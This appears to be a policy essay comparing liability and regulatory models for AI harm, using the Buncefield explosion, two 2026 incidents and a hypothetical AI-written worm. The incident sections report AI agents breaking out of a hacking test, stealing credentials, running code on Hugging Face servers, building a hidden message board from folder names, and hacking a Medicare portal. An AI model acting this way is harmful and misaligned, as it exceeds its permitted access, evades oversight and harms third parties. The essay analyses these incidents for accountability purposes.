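The major-hazard regulations had required the operators to take all necessary measures before anything went wrong, but they did not prevent the accident. A safety report listing a gauge, two alarms and an independent switch would look reassuring, and only someone who visited the tank could discover that the switch was not locked in place. After the accident, however, regulators could make other depots apply its lessons, which a court awarding damages cannot do. The Environment Agency (2025) describes how it worked with HSE and the industry on new standards for fuel storage.

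Victims received money only through the civil claims. In May 2008 the claimants won judgment on negligence because Total and HOSL admitted that one or other of them was responsible for a supervisor's carelessness. The claimants therefore did not need the criminal convictions, which came later.

Much of the trial that autumn was about which oil company would pay. Total owned 60% of HOSL and Chevron 40%, so Chevron's share of £750 million in claims would have been £300 million. The court held that Total had controlled the filling of the tank and was responsible for its employees, according to a summary by the barristers at Maitland Chambers. Total and Chevron had agreed to pay claims 60/40 in the meantime, so the dispute did not have to delay payments to victims. After an AI accident, the developer, the company that hosts the model and the business that uses it might blame one another in the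 same way, and victims could not count on any of them to pay before the dispute was settled.

The claimants also relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English strict-liability rule, but it mattered less once the defendants had admitted negligence. Claims for lost business were harder. Shell sued because it could supply less fuel to its customers, and it lost at trial under the rule that a claimant cannot recover purely financial loss, as i-law explains. Shell won on this point in the Court of Appeal, in *Shell UK Ltd & Ors v Total UK Ltd & Ors* (2010), because it was a beneficial owner of the damaged tanks and pipelines. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent has disabled its web host owns none of the damaged equipment, so its claim would probably fail.

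No law like the Price-Anderson Act capped the claims or guaranteed that anyone could pay them. Victims recovered because Total was rich. Motherwell went into liquidation before the civil trial, and if it had been the only company at fault, the victims might have received very little.

Buncefield would barely count as a catastrophe under the state AI laws, which require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Claims came to about $1.3 billion at the exchange rate of the time, but that included lost trade as well as property damage. The Seveso rules instead apply according to how much fuel a site holds. The depot held over 35 million liters, or at least 26,000 tonnes, which is above today's upper-tier threshold of 25,000 tonnes, although several operators shared the depot.

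### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents had to break into software on computers with no direct connection to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

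Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and agents that were stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere. On July 8 they reached the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face's datasets might contain the answers, and on July 10 one of them found the publicly exposed credentials of 14 Hugging Face users. OpenAI reported in its technical account that between July 11 and July 13 agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

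Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent and did not know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until July 20, nine days after the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. It told the public on July 21.

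Nobody was hurt, and neither company's account gives a figure for the loss. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but it found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on other services.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test, and staff decided they did not need to stop the run. On July 5 investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

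### Which rules would have covered the breach?

The British general duty would not have applied even if OpenAI had run the test in London, because stolen code and rebuilt servers do not endanger anyone's health or safety. The AI LEAD Act, the US Senate's liability bill, covers property damage and financial loss, but it is unclear whether companies like Hugging Face can sue under it. The US Attorney General or a state attorney general could bring the case instead.

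If a British-style duty did cover this kind of harm, OpenAI would have had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That would be difficult, because after the breach it removed the package service from its research environment and, for a time, blocked all outgoing network traffic. OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but slower research is hardly a grossly disproportionate sacrifice for keeping hacking agents off the internet. OpenAI had also seen agents misuse the package service before the breach.

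The major-hazard model already applied to OpenAI in part, because California's rules on assessing catastrophic risk cover a developer's internal models. The breach was far below the catastrophe thresholds, and LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether OpenAI had to report it. Because nobody was hurt, the breach was not a reportable loss of control under the California definition that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) sets out. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the agents' hidden message board, built partly out of folder names, counts as deceiving the developer to get around its controls, which no court has decided. In Europe, the breach could plausibly fit only the category of "serious harm to property or the environment", according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

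Suppose California dropped the requirement of injury and made developers report any serious loss of control. The deadline would then decide whether a report could have helped:

| OpenAI's discovery | Report due under California's 15 days | Report due under New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 alarm | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5 compromise | July 20 | July 8 |

Both 72-hour reports would have arrived before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, while both 15-day reports could have arrived afterward. But an early report only helps if the official who reads it can act. A British inspector can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do. Combining the major-hazard model's reporting duty with the power to issue prohibition notices under the general duty might have stopped the tests in time.

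A strict liability claim for ultrahazardous activities would probably have failed, even though OpenAI was running the model itself and so could not have argued that it was merely a seller. The doctrine covers dangers that remain after reasonable care, and OpenAI's own evidence suggests that reasonable care would have been enough. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Courts would also have had to extend the doctrine to cover stolen data and the cost of an investigation.

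Ordinary negligence is therefore Hugging Face's best claim. The missed warnings are good evidence of carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Causation would be unusually easy to prove, because the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. The obstacle would be that negligence law often does not compensate purely financial harm.

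Hugging Face may never sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A negligence claim doesn't require malice, but liability deters a developer only if it expects its victims to sue. An inspector could act without a complaint from Hugging Face.

Compulsory insurance would have changed little for Hugging Face. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so Hugging Face would still have had to win a negligence claim, and OpenAI could presumably pay the damages without insurance. Insurance could have mattered earlier if the insurer had required tighter isolation as a condition of cover after the July 5 compromise.

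### The Medicare portal

The agents had already broken into an Australian government website, and in that case the victim learned of the breach much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

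OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after searching old test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff noticed the email the next day. The agency had been unaware of the breach for 84 days. Australia's prime minister objected to the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

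The four models lead to much the same results as for Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the loss was small. Liability was no use to Services Australia while it did not know that it had a claim. A reporting duty would have helped only partly. With a deadline of 15 days after discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email, but the duty would not have shortened the earlier weeks when OpenAI had not noticed the breach. A report under California's law also goes to a Californian office, not to the Australian government. Since 1982, the Seveso rules have dealt with accidents that cross borders, and an AI law would need a similar clause to help victims abroad.

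### A stranger does $200 billion of damage

Both of these breaches involved AI models that OpenAI was running itself, and neither did much damage. A much harder case is a catastrophe that somebody else causes on purpose. Suppose a criminal with no money uses a released AI model to write a computer worm and direct its attacks. The worm wrecks equipment around the world and does $200 billion of damage. The developer has $5 billion in assets, as in Ramakrishnan's example. How the four models apply depends partly on whether the criminal used the AI model on the developer's computers or downloaded its weights.

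**The general duty.** In Ramakrishnan's example, the best safety program costs $190 million more than the cheapest and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. That saves

0.9% × $200 billion = $1.8 billion

in expected harm. A general duty that counted property damage would require the best program even without a disproportion factor. The developer's limited assets would not excuse it, whereas under strict liability they made the cheapest program its best choice. The regulator would still need some idea of those probabilities, which nobody can measure well.

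The duty could also require a developer that runs the model itself to watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. For downloadable weights, the main precaution would be to withhold them. A developer that published them would have to show that withholding them was not reasonably practicable. It is untested whether it could count the benefits to the public as part of the sacrifice, or only its own costs. It is also untested whether section 3 of the 1974 Act makes a developer responsible for a stranger's crime. Section 3 covers only risks to people, such as patients in a hospital that the worm shuts down.

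A conviction would not help the victims much, since any fine would come out of the same $5 billion that they were claiming.

**The major-hazard model.** The state laws would have required the developer to publish a safety framework and a risk assessment before releasing the model. But the attack might not fit the laws' untested definition of a catastrophic risk, because a person directed it. If the developer had broken its own framework, California could have sought $1 million per violation, with each penalty equal to 0.0005% of the damage.

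A regulator with Seveso-style powers could forbid the release if it found the developer's safety measures seriously deficient. This power matters most for downloadable weights, because no one can stop the model from spreading after release. The European Commission can order a recall, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

**Strict liability.** Under existing American law, courts would probably exempt a developer that publishes weights from strict liability, as they exempt other sellers. No court has decided whether the exemption also covers a developer that runs the model for customers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability in both versions of the accident because the damage exceeds $1 billion, but for downloadable weights the liability would last only five years.

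Victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. If the criminal used a downloaded copy, the victims might not know which developer to sue. If they won their case, $5 billion would cover 2.5 cents of each dollar of damage.

Without a strict-liability statute, victims would have to prove that the developer was careless and that it should be liable for someone else's crime. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would make it harder for them to win. It would protect a developer from liability for harms such as $1 billion of property damage if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Under such a law, a developer that was careless but not reckless, and had published its reports, could owe the worm's victims nothing. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting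 liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

**Capped and insured liability.** If liability were insured and capped at $15.5 billion, the victims would receive 7.75 cents per dollar of loss. With the same compulsory insurance but no cap, they could also claim the developer's $5 billion and would receive just over 10 cents. The cap would harm victims far more if the developer could pay the whole $200 billion, because they would still receive 7.75 cents per dollar instead of full compensation.

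Insurance also pays only if someone is liable, so if the developer were exempt as a seller, its policy would pay nothing, however large. The Price-Anderson Act reduces this problem because its funds cover anyone who is liable for the accident, including a valve maker. An AI law that copied this could in theory cover the criminal's liability, so victims would not have to prove anything against the developer. But nobody has tested the idea for software, and insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate crimes.

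### The results in one table

The table assumes that the developer in the $200 billion case has $5 billion and that an insurance scheme would provide $15.5 billion. "Untested" marks an answer that depends on a point no court has decided. The last row shows what each model would need from another.

| | General duty | Major-hazard regime | Strict liability | Capped and insured liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
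| **Required beforehand** | Every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Safety documents; under Seveso, also a regulator's conclusions before opening | Nothing | Insurance, and whatever the insurer demands |
| **What a victim must prove** | Negligence, in a separate claim | Negligence, in a separate claim | That the activity qualifies and caused the harm | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires |
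| **Who pays** | The company pays fines to the state | The company pays fines to the state | The company, until its assets run out | Insurers and other developers, up to the cap |
| **Buncefield** | Convicted Total and two equipment firms | Convicted HOSL and British Pipeline Agency | Claimed, but negligence was already admitted | No such scheme; Total could pay |
| **Hugging Face and Medicare** | No, because there was no risk to health or safety | Below the catastrophe thresholds; duty to report Hugging Face breach untested | Probably not, because care could have prevented the breaches; untested | Only if OpenAI was liable under another rule |
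| **$200 billion, developer's servers** | Requires monitoring of users; liability for a stranger's crime untested | State laws may not cover a human-directed attack; untested | Untested in court; covered by the Institute's bill, 2.5 cents per dollar | 7.75 cents per dollar, if the developer is liable |
| **$200 billion, downloaded weights** | May require withholding the weights; untested | Seveso-style powers could stop the release, but nobody can recall copies | Probably exempt as a seller; covered by the Institute's bill for five years | Nothing if the developer is exempt or nobody can identify the model |
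| **What another model would add** | Incident reports, so that inspectors know when to act | A liability rule, so that victims receive something | Insurance, so that there is money to collect | Strict liability, so that the fund pays without proof of carelessness |

Even under strict liability backed by insurance, victims cannot claim against a developer if the criminal used downloaded weights and nobody can tell whose they were. A shared fund like the one for American reactors could compensate them. Frontier developers would contribute whenever victims showed that the criminal had used a member's model, without having to show which member's. Careful developers would then pay for harm involving careless developers' models, so they would want a regulator to set conditions that developers must meet before publishing weights. The fund would still pay nothing if the model came from a developer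 outside it.
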